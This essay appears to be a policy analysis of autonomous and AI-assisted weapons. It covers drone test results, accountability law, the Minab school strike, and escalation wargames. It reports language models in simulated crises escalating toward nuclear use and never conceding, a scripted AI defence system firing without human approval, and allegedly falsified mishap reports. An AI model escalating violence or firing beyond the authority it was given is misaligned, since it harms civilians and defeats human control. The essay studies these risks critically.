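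A former product manager also alleges that Shield AI altered its mishap reports and told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. The company says these claims lack merit, and the case is unresolved. In another test, two Shield AI employees flew a small plane near a V-BAT to check whether it could detect and avoid other aircraft. It didn't detect them, and they had to steer out of the way. This fits the case for human supervision, since people made up for a software failure, although they had the advantage of knowing where the drone was.

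The Air Force's uncrewed jets have had more success. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that the YFQ-42A flew its first semi-autonomous mission in February 2026, using software from Collins Aerospace. About two weeks later, its rival, Anduril's YFQ-44A, switched software mid-flight. After the April crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the Air Force preferred to take risks in testing rather than in operations, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). That preference is sound if the testing is hard enough to expose the faults.

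In the week General Atomics paused its flights, ordinary operators flew several sorties with the YFQ-44A, with no test pilots or engineers at the controls. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that Helfrich argued afterwards that an "85% solution" in service today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. Anduril makes the same argument in its reply to critics. The 85% figure describes how finished a product is, not how often it is right. An aircraft may be very useful even if it lacks 15 percent of its planned features, but if it picks the wrong target 15 percent of the time, it is useless outside a free-fire zone.

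On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AMRAAM missile over the Mojave Desert. In the test, the jet first carried inert missiles to check its handling, then received simulated firing orders to check that it obeyed them precisely, and finally fired at a digital target. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White said the jet carried out the firing sequence by itself within limits that a pilot had set. The shot was therefore good evidence that the jet can carry out an order to fire, but it didn't test whether the jet could decide when to fire.

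The tests are becoming more realistic. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported that the Air Force's fighter drones would join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft (*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, now called the FQ-44, in flight by giving it broad instructions from the cockpit (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

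These results support letting software do more of the flying, with a person ready to handle breakdowns. They give almost no support for letting the software choose targets alone, because nobody has published a test of that.

### Who checks the tests

Makers choose which results to announce, so an independent examiner matters. The Pentagon's examiner is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standard. Under the directive, the office also decides what data the services must collect once an autonomous weapon is in use.

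In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill, which the committee finished marking up in June 2026, would add to the office's work by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

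A smaller office can be defended because the services run most of the tests themselves and an extra layer of review can delay a weapon that soldiers need. But the services also want their own programmes to succeed, and fewer outside examiners will now have to judge more systems that change more often. Cutting the office particularly weakens the case for the autonomy-forward posture, which relies on testing in place of a human reviewer.

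The Senate committee's bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be its most useful provision on reliability. If every service and supplier had to report both its failures and its number of uses there, operators of one fleet could learn about faults found in another, and disputes like the one over the V-BAT would be easier to settle.

### Is it enough to be better than people?

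Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine only has to be better than the people it replaces, not nearly perfect. The argument is strong because soldiers shoot the wrong people, and if a machine would do so less often, requiring a human decision means more people die by mistake.

The mistaken shooting Ramos describes is an example of the human error such a machine would have to improve on. The platoon had elite troops, air support and working radios, but it was 20 hours into a 27-hour battle and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

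Such software might not have helped. If every input agreed, it may have had no contradiction to find, and it could have made the platoon leader even more confident. Ramos, like the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots, needed an independent check, and a system that also tracked where the other Rangers were would have had a better chance of helping.

Ramos's main argument for leaving the decision to people is that close combat requires a kind of judgement that AI "structurally cannot" replace. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier reads the situation to work out which. In Ramos's view, software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and more data won't fix that. The example shows why a street is harder for autonomy than open sky, but not that software will always do worse there than an exhausted 20-year-old soldier. Settling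 that would require measuring how often each gets it right, and one mistaken shooting can't establish the rate for soldiers.

There seems to be no good public figure for the human error rate. Armies investigate known mistakes, but they rarely count correct decisions or mistakes that nobody noticed. Without that baseline, the claim that software is "better than people" can't be tested. The claim is also easy to manipulate by choosing which people to compare the software with. Software that makes fewer errors than a tired platoon on a mountain may make more than a rested officer with two camera views and five minutes to think.

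A fair comparison would give the same scenes, sensor feeds and time limits to trained crews working alone, software working alone, and crews using the software as an adviser. The last group matters most, because a force that can buy the software can usually keep the crew as well. An opposing team would choose the decoys and jamming, and some crews would take the test after a night without sleep. The examiners would count wrongful attacks, missed targets and the harm from each, since hitting a bus full of passengers does more harm than hitting an empty lorry. They would report results for each setting separately, because software might well be better than people at spotting missiles over open sea but much worse in a town.

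The number of strikes each method produces also matters. In Shereshevsky's illustration, the AI system would generate about 18,000 targets a year, against 100 for the human-led process. If people were wrong about 5 percent of their targets and the machine about 1 percent, the machine's error rate would be a fifth of the humans', but it would produce about 180 wrongful targets a year against their five. A commander might accept that if the extra strikes shortened the war. To keep the number of mistakes from rising, the machine's error rate would have to be about 1/180 of the humans'.

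## Who is answerable when an engagement goes wrong?

Five main parties could be answerable when an engagement goes wrong: the operator who watched or approved it, the commander who ordered the mission, the official who approved the weapon for service, the company that developed the weapon, and the state whose forces used it. A lower error rate doesn't settle which of them should answer for the errors that remain. Answering can mean going to prison, losing a command, paying compensation or admitting a breach of international law. Each of these consequences has its own test, so a state can owe reparations for a strike in which none of its soldiers committed a crime.

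### What each form of responsibility requires

| Form | Who answers | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | An individual | The person committed the crime with intent and knowledge or, in some courts, recklessly | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A commander | Subordinates committed a crime; the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or punish it | Prison |
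| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation | Reparations |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect in the product caused the harm | Compensation |

Most mistaken strikes leave no one criminally guilty. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to attack civilians, which an officer who sincerely mistook a school for a barracks did not. Some courts have required less than intent, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness. But Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the laws of war is a war crime, so an army can break the rule that it must check its targets even if no one in it is a war criminal.

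Some of these cases can be prosecuted as dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Joseph Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), argues that Article 92 is more realistic than the Rome Statute for targeting mistakes, because a prosecutor need only prove that a legal duty existed and that someone culpably neglected it. That could cover an operator who didn't look at the video, or an official who approved a weapon despite a known fault.

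Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons poorly because it depends on a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. If the only failure was in the software, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own order was criminal, which means proving that the commander acted with intent or recklessness.

State responsibility is the easiest to establish, because the conduct of a country's armed forces counts as the country's own, whether a soldier or a program made the mistake, and nobody has to find a guilty individual. The state does have a defence if its forces took every feasible precaution, because their duty is to take care, not to be right every time. Enforcement is the weak point. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for shooting down Flight 655, and in a 1996 settlement the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families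 without accepting legal liability.

Product liability is weaker still, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors that build equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warn the government of the dangers they know about. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because US law bars suits over the military's wartime combat activities. The developer is therefore more likely to answer to its customer than to the victims, as L3Harris reportedly did when the Pentagon paused its contract after the boat collision off California.

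### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules. At some point the maker can no longer predict its behaviour and the operator can no longer control it, so it is unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine.

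Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if its choices come from its own experience.
3. The commander's order does not determine which targets the weapon attacks, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
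4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is responsible, so using such weapons is wrong.

The usual reply is to reject the third step. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land but is still responsible for shelling a town, because the officer knew roughly how far the shells would spread and chose to fire. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that its choices are hard to predict has likewise chosen to take that risk. Sparrow considered the artillery comparison and thought it would fail once weapons really chose their own targets. US policy is in line with the usual reply, since Directive 3000.09 makes the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons responsible for using them with appropriate care.

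Matthias's argument also fits some weapons better than others, because many don't learn during a mission and their software changes only when it is updated. These weapons can still behave unexpectedly. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of "emergent behaviour", in which the parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody programmed. They write that this could produce unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting in a battle management system. A force can test for some of this, which makes the gap narrower than Matthias feared but doesn't close it.

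The reply identifies someone who is answerable, but that person may not be guilty of a crime. A commander who uses a well-tested weapon within its limits isn't reckless, even if it kills a bus driver. Nor is a soldier who makes an honest mistake. At scale, however, the approximate number of errors is foreseeable, even if the individual errors are not. If a force launches 10,000 attacks with an error rate of 0.1 percent, it can expect about ten to go wrong. The official who accepted that rate accepted those errors, and can reasonably be expected to defend that decision in public.

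### Blame without control

The opposite failure is to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Years of automation had eroded the pilots' skill at flying by hand, and they had little practice doing it at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and received much of the blame.

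People in this position are sometimes partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Crash investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers. The company had given the driver a long, dull job that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

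An operator in the hypothetical hill patrol could be in the same position if the countdown ran out unwatched and the drone destroyed a logging truck. An inquiry could truthfully find that the operator had the power to stop the attack. The officer who approves 50 targets in nine minutes is even more exposed to blame, because that officer is on record as approving every strike. Software can also make people feel less responsible before a strike, an effect Zampaglione and colleagues call a "moral buffer". An approver who feels that the machine shares the decision may therefore check less carefully, but the machine will take none of the blame if the strike goes wrong.

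Accountability can fail under either approach. An autonomy-forward force can divide control among so many people that the commander points to the tests, the testers point to the commander's order, and the developer points to the customer's specifications. It can avoid this by naming, before launch, an officer who accepts the risk and must set the limits. A human-supervised force can always identify who approved an engagement, but that person may have had no real chance to judge it. To prevent this, the force has to give the approver enough time and information, and the authority to refuse without being punished for causing delay. An inquiry would also need a record of what the approver saw.

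### The tanks that scattered

Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, describes a tank formation that breaks up before a drone swarm arrives. This case is harder than it looks. Suppose the tanks can drive at 20 kilometres an hour and the drones arrive half an hour after scouts saw them. Each tank could then be anywhere within ten kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres.

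If the drones find the tanks still close together, the commander selected them. But if the drones spread out and attack whatever they recognise as a tank, the commander chose a type of target and an area, and the software selected each vehicle. Tan thinks this arguably breaks the chain of human judgement behind the original approval, even if the swarm stays inside the area it was sent to search. The break may matter little in law unless the swarm hits something other than an enemy tank, because an enemy tank is normally a lawful target whichever formation it belongs to.

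Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks, but the tanks have moved, and the drone destroys a tractor and kills the farmer. The commander could easily have foreseen the move, since tanks often relocate when they expect an attack. If the order didn't say what to do in that case, it left the choice to the software, and the commander should answer for that. A criminal conviction would require more, such as evidence that the commander had read a warning that the software confuses tractors with tanks. Command responsibility in the strict legal sense probably wouldn't apply, because no subordinate committed a crime.

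The commander could not have foreseen a recognition fault that nobody had reported. If the developer knew about the fault and hid it, the developer is to blame. If the tests never included farm vehicles, the official who approved the weapon has to explain why. The operator should answer only if the link was working and there was time to see the tractor and call off the drone. The state may have to answer for its forces' failure to take precautions, whichever of these people was at fault.

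A better order would tell the drones to attack only tanks within 500 metres of the reported position and otherwise fly home. If a drone then attacked a tractor eight kilometres away, the fault would clearly lie in its design or testing. However, most of the scattered tanks would escape. If the link held, the drones could instead send back pictures so that the operator could select each tank afresh. Fewer tanks would escape, and there would be no doubt about who had chosen the targets.

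### The school in Minab

The most prominent real case involves a different kind of software. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, most of them children, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

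Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon used at Minab as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that planners send to a location they have chosen, so it didn't search for a target itself. The dispute over AI concerns Maven, the software US staffs use to find targets, rank them and match them to weapons. Minab is therefore evidence about how people approve targets when software helps them work fast, not about how well an unmanned weapon selects its own targets.

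Outdated information is the best-supported cause. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility, although satellite images showed a playground and the walls and separate entrances that now divided the school from the base. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, also describes a missed note from an analyst and systems that didn't exchange data.

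Accounts of the software's part have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that a fixed site like this one would probably have been on a target list the US had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Those reviewers could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but the sources didn't know whether anyone had.

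By September, the reporting was less favourable to the software. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that it had found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as the old data and the wrong classification. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts could plausibly be right. People may have left a wrong entry in the database, and Maven may then have turned it into a recommendation before anyone checked it. Outsiders can't confirm this while the inquiry remains unpublished.

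The military used AI widely in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people shared the work and had probably prepared many of the targets in advance. Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

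Nobody has publicly established who approved the strike, how long that person looked at the target, or whether the decision would have been different without Maven. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but he was speaking as an outsider. If so, the Minab strike had the human approval that supporters of supervision ask for and still went wrong.

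Witnesses made a similar point at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI takes on more of the work, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was the judgement of critics, and it didn't settle what happened at Minab. But Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven and hardly an opponent of military AI, had already warned in March of "short-circuiting critical human review".

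### Who answers for Minab?

The day after the hearing, the UN mission said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), says the mission based its conclusion on a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission should have said more to make the case convincing. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), in Opinio Juris, is blunter in its criticism. An earlier Lawfare article argued that individuals who acted recklessly enough could be guilty of a war crime, and that failing to keep no-strike lists current could break the laws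 of war even if no individual was guilty.

The case against the attacking state is stronger than the case against any known individual. Amnesty International argues that relying on outdated intelligence would seriously violate the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. That is hard to dispute if the published accounts of the old data are right, because the signs of a school had been visible for years. A preface to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a military facility. Iran may have broken its own duty to protect civilians by doing so, but the attacker would still have had to verify the target.

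Below the level of the state, the sailors who launched the missile are poor candidates for blame if they received only coordinates and could not check them. The people who maintained the database, reviewed the target and set the pace of the campaign had more control, as did those who decided how much effort to put into protecting civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Whether it would have caught this error is unknown, but Lawfare was right to want investigators to ask.

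In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and US Central Command, which ran the campaign, then held on to it. The report was still unpublished in late October. Without it, the public can't tell whether the cause was an analyst's neglect, a commander's haste or a fault in the software.

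The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help, since Albergotti notes that a simple internet search might have revealed the school. But the new checks need to draw on outside information, such as recent satellite images or public listings, because software that checked the target only against the old database would have found no mismatch.

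## Does greater autonomy make escalation more likely?

When a strike goes wrong between two states that aren't yet at war, the victim's government may retaliate long before an inquiry establishes what happened. The war was already in its first day when a missile hit the school in Minab, but a similar mistake against a rival's warship during a standoff could start a war.

Escalation means that a conflict becomes more intense or spreads to new areas. Autonomy probably makes escalation more likely when software can open fire, and less likely when the software only keeps people out of range. Some systems let software open fire without keeping people out of range, and others do the reverse. A remotely piloted Predator drone has nobody on board, but a person decides when it fires. A warship with its air defences on automatic carries hundreds of people, but software decides when to fire.

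### When machines respond to machines

The software of two armies might react to each other and start a "flash war", according to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official cited in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). He compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another caused the Dow Jones share index to lose nearly 9 percent within minutes and recover in less than an hour. The crash eased after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but nobody can pause both sides of a battle.

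*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND, 2020) describes the best-known test of whether greater autonomy makes escalation more likely. It was a wargame in which the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance a dominant China, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and some changed the settings to show resolve. The speed of the machines led to unintended escalation.

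Before the game, the researchers wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that it was "a different game" once the simulated fighting killed people.

RAND's exploratory wargame shows that fast escalation is plausible but not how often it would happen, because it was a single game and, as in any wargame, someone had to decide what the imaginary machines did. The players' use of autonomy settings to make threats is more revealing, because a rival can't see a software setting the way it can see an aircraft carrier arrive, and may not notice the threat until the weapons fire. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

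A flash war also requires weapons that can reach each other quickly. If a retaliatory drone takes 40 minutes to arrive, leaders have that long to call it back, if they can still communicate with it. The danger is greatest where armed systems already face each other at close range, as when two fleets are in the same strait.

### Accidents that look like attacks

A single faulty shot can cause escalation if the other side thinks it was deliberate. Suppose software wrongly opens fire in one of every 10,000 close encounters, and two navies have 50 such encounters a day. The software would then fire wrongly about once every 200 days. In a standoff, that might be the only shot anyone had fired, while during a war it would go unnoticed among thousands of deliberate ones.

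In autumn 2025, Keating played in a wargame on this problem run by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The players, who were political staffers and China specialists, acted as senior members of China's top military body during a crisis over Taiwan. A naval commander asked them to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had been 95 percent accurate in tests, and the players agreed to use it but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later, it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people and bringing the two countries close to war.

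The malfunction was scripted, so the game provides no evidence about how often such systems fail. It does illustrate a weakness of human approval, which protects against a bad recommendation but not against a fault in the software that is supposed to wait for approval. Keating also reports that every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. That suggests people are reluctant to hand over the decision, although the players were staffers in a conference room with no real ships at risk.

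Uncrewed weapons can also make it harder to tell who attacked. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day war game that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held in November 2025. Former US officials, scholars and industry experts played out a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan in which the United States had long-range autonomous submarines. A Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Soon afterwards the frigate exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The team playing China assumed that the Americans were involved, declared a full blockade and fired on bases in Taiwan, and the war was still escalating when the game ended.

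An unseen torpedo from a crewed submarine could have caused the same reaction, and the frigate had just given others a reason to attack it. But the drones added to the confusion. Some belonged openly to the US military, the US government ran others that it could deny owning, and researchers and private contractors had their own, so even a true American denial would have been hard to believe.

Accidents don't have to escalate. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to land on Hainan Island, where China held them for 11 days. Both aircraft had people at the controls, and the two governments settled the dispute without fighting.

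### When nobody is on board

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the best evidence that unmanned systems can limit escalation. The study divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in an ally's airspace. Four teams were told they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three were told they had lost an MC-12 plane and its crew of four. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

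None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike regardless of the aircraft, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group. The discussions differed as well. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," while a colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off".

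Lin-Greenberg also asked 158 US military officers to choose among five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

The teams that lost drones still responded. One flew a show of force near the disputed area. Another threatened to strike if it happened again and planned to send fighter escorts with future drones, which would put pilots back in danger. The experiments tested only the loss of an unarmed drone flown remotely by a person. They support taking people off dangerous flights, but they don't show how a government would respond if a drone killed someone without a person making that decision.

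The same restraint can encourage leaders to take more risks. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* describes Lin-Greenberg's argument that leaders are more willing to use force when their own people are safe, which makes confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players who expected no retaliation were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones.

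The total risk depends on both effects:

Expected escalations = number of confrontations × chance that each one escalates

Suppose crewed patrols lead to 100 confrontations and 10 of them escalate. If drones cut the chance of escalation from 10 percent to 4 percent, but leaders send enough of them to double the number of confrontations, the number that escalate falls to 8. If confrontations triple, it rises to 12. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured both the change in confrontations and the change in escalation risk for the same pair of rivals.

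### Iran and the Global Hawk

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tensions were already high because the US had left the Iran nuclear deal the year before. The US responded with a cyberattack instead of a military strike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident didn't start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump gave the same reason, saying that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

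The outcome fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, but the destruction of an unmanned drone still brought the United States close to a strike, and restraint depended on one person's late decision. Trump said that US forces had been ready to strike three sites and that he had stopped them ten minutes beforehand, after a general estimated that 150 people would die. Trump considered that toll disproportionate to the loss of the drone.

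An Iranian commander also said that Iran could have shot down a crewed American patrol plane nearby but chose not to. If that is true, Iran may have picked the drone because it expected a milder response. The absence of a crew would then have made the attack more likely and the retaliation weaker.

This case can't show what Trump would have done if a pilot had died, or whether another president would have called off the strike. It also reveals little about autonomous weapons, because the Global Hawk was unarmed and made no decision to use force.

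Two incidents between Russia and Turkey in 2015 offer a closer comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, which may have made Moscow angrier.

### Orders that outlast their purpose

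A government can authorize a weapon to fire and then change its mind. Keating describes a thought experiment about the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. Horowitz imagined that President Kennedy, who had ordered a naval blockade of Cuba, also had automated ships set to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to get through.

Such a threat might work because Kennedy wouldn't need to give another order, so the Soviets couldn't hope that he would lose his nerve. It is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason.

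A leader who hands the decision to fire to a machine may later want to back down. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy let a Soviet tanker, the Bucharest, pass the US quarantine line without a search. A machine ordered to fire on anything that crossed the line would have fired on the tanker unless someone had changed the orders in time.

People can act on outdated orders too. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo while under attack from depth charges and unable to contact Moscow. By most accounts, another officer on board objected. Members of a crew can at least argue about whether an order still makes sense.

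The problem is hardest to solve under water. The submarines in Aquatic Tiger had to stay submerged and mostly silent to avoid detection, so they followed instructions programmed before they left. If two governments agreed to a ceasefire at noon, a drone that next made contact at midnight could attack a ship in the meantime.

The pressure to delegate decisions to machines also varies between governments. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government confident in that ability can wait for better information, while one that fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes has more reason to let machines act.

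Delegation can also make restraint easier. A force can set its drones to hold fire even when they are shot at, which it could hardly ask of a crew. Losing three drones costs money, but the government may then have a night to find out who fired and why before it responds.

### What chatbot wargames can tell us

Several recent studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. The results are evidence about language models rather than drones, because the software that guides an interceptor doesn't reason like a chatbot playing a president. They still matter to commanders who ask chatbots for advice, as Keating reports the top US general in South Korea regularly does.

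Payne ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models. In some turns, the program randomly replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession or withdrew. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations.

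League and Dawson, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result from Payne's. In their game, models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute repeatedly found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their models could also propose any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so it isn't clear which difference between the studies mattered.

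The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions.

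An officer who asks a chatbot once could therefore get advice that the chatbot would contradict a minute later. Asking several times would expose that inconsistency, but not a bias that affects every answer. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which would give the same wrong weight a hundred times.

### A shot across the river

A hypothetical border incident shows how much can depend on the rule for returning fire. A northern country has six armed drones patrolling its side of a river. At 2 a.m., a nervous young soldier on the southern bank fires a machine gun without orders and destroys one of them. The drones, the software and the officer on duty are the same under both postures, which differ only in that rule.

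| Time | Human-supervised: an officer must approve return fire | Autonomy-forward: drones may return fire |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The soldier destroys a drone. | The soldier destroys a drone. |
| 2:00:05 | The other five drones pull back and keep their cameras on the bank. | Another drone fires at the gun, killing the soldier and two others. |
| 2:02 | The officer sees one gun and no advancing troops, and refuses permission to fire. | The officer finds the drones and a southern outpost shooting at each other. |
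| 2:10 | The northern commander phones the southern one to ask what happened. | The northern commander phones too, but three southerners are dead. |
| Morning | The north demands payment for the drone. | The southern government faces calls for revenge. |

No northerner has died in either version, so the northern government can respond mildly. In the autonomy-forward version, however, the south has lost three people to the return fire. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found applies to the side that lost only a machine, so it no longer applies to the south.

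If the south has armed drones with the same rule, the exchange could grow much faster. At one shot every five seconds, the two sides would fire 24 times in the two minutes the northern officer needs to understand what is happening.

The slower rule can also get people killed. If the first shot is the start of a raid on a northern outpost with 12 soldiers, the attackers could reach it while the officer studies the video. The rule could instead depend on who is in danger. If the gunfire threatens only drones, the drones pull back. If rockets are heading for the outpost, an automatic system may shoot them down, but attacking the people who launched them still requires approval.

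### Limits, recall and hotlines

Geographic limits can prevent some of these encounters. The northern country could lock its drones' weapons within five kilometres of the river, while still letting the drones fly there to watch. The lock should also engage wherever a drone's position becomes too uncertain. The V-BAT that lost GPS in Ukraine flew some 60 kilometres the wrong way, and an armed drone that did the same could cross a border while its navigation system still placed it over its own territory.

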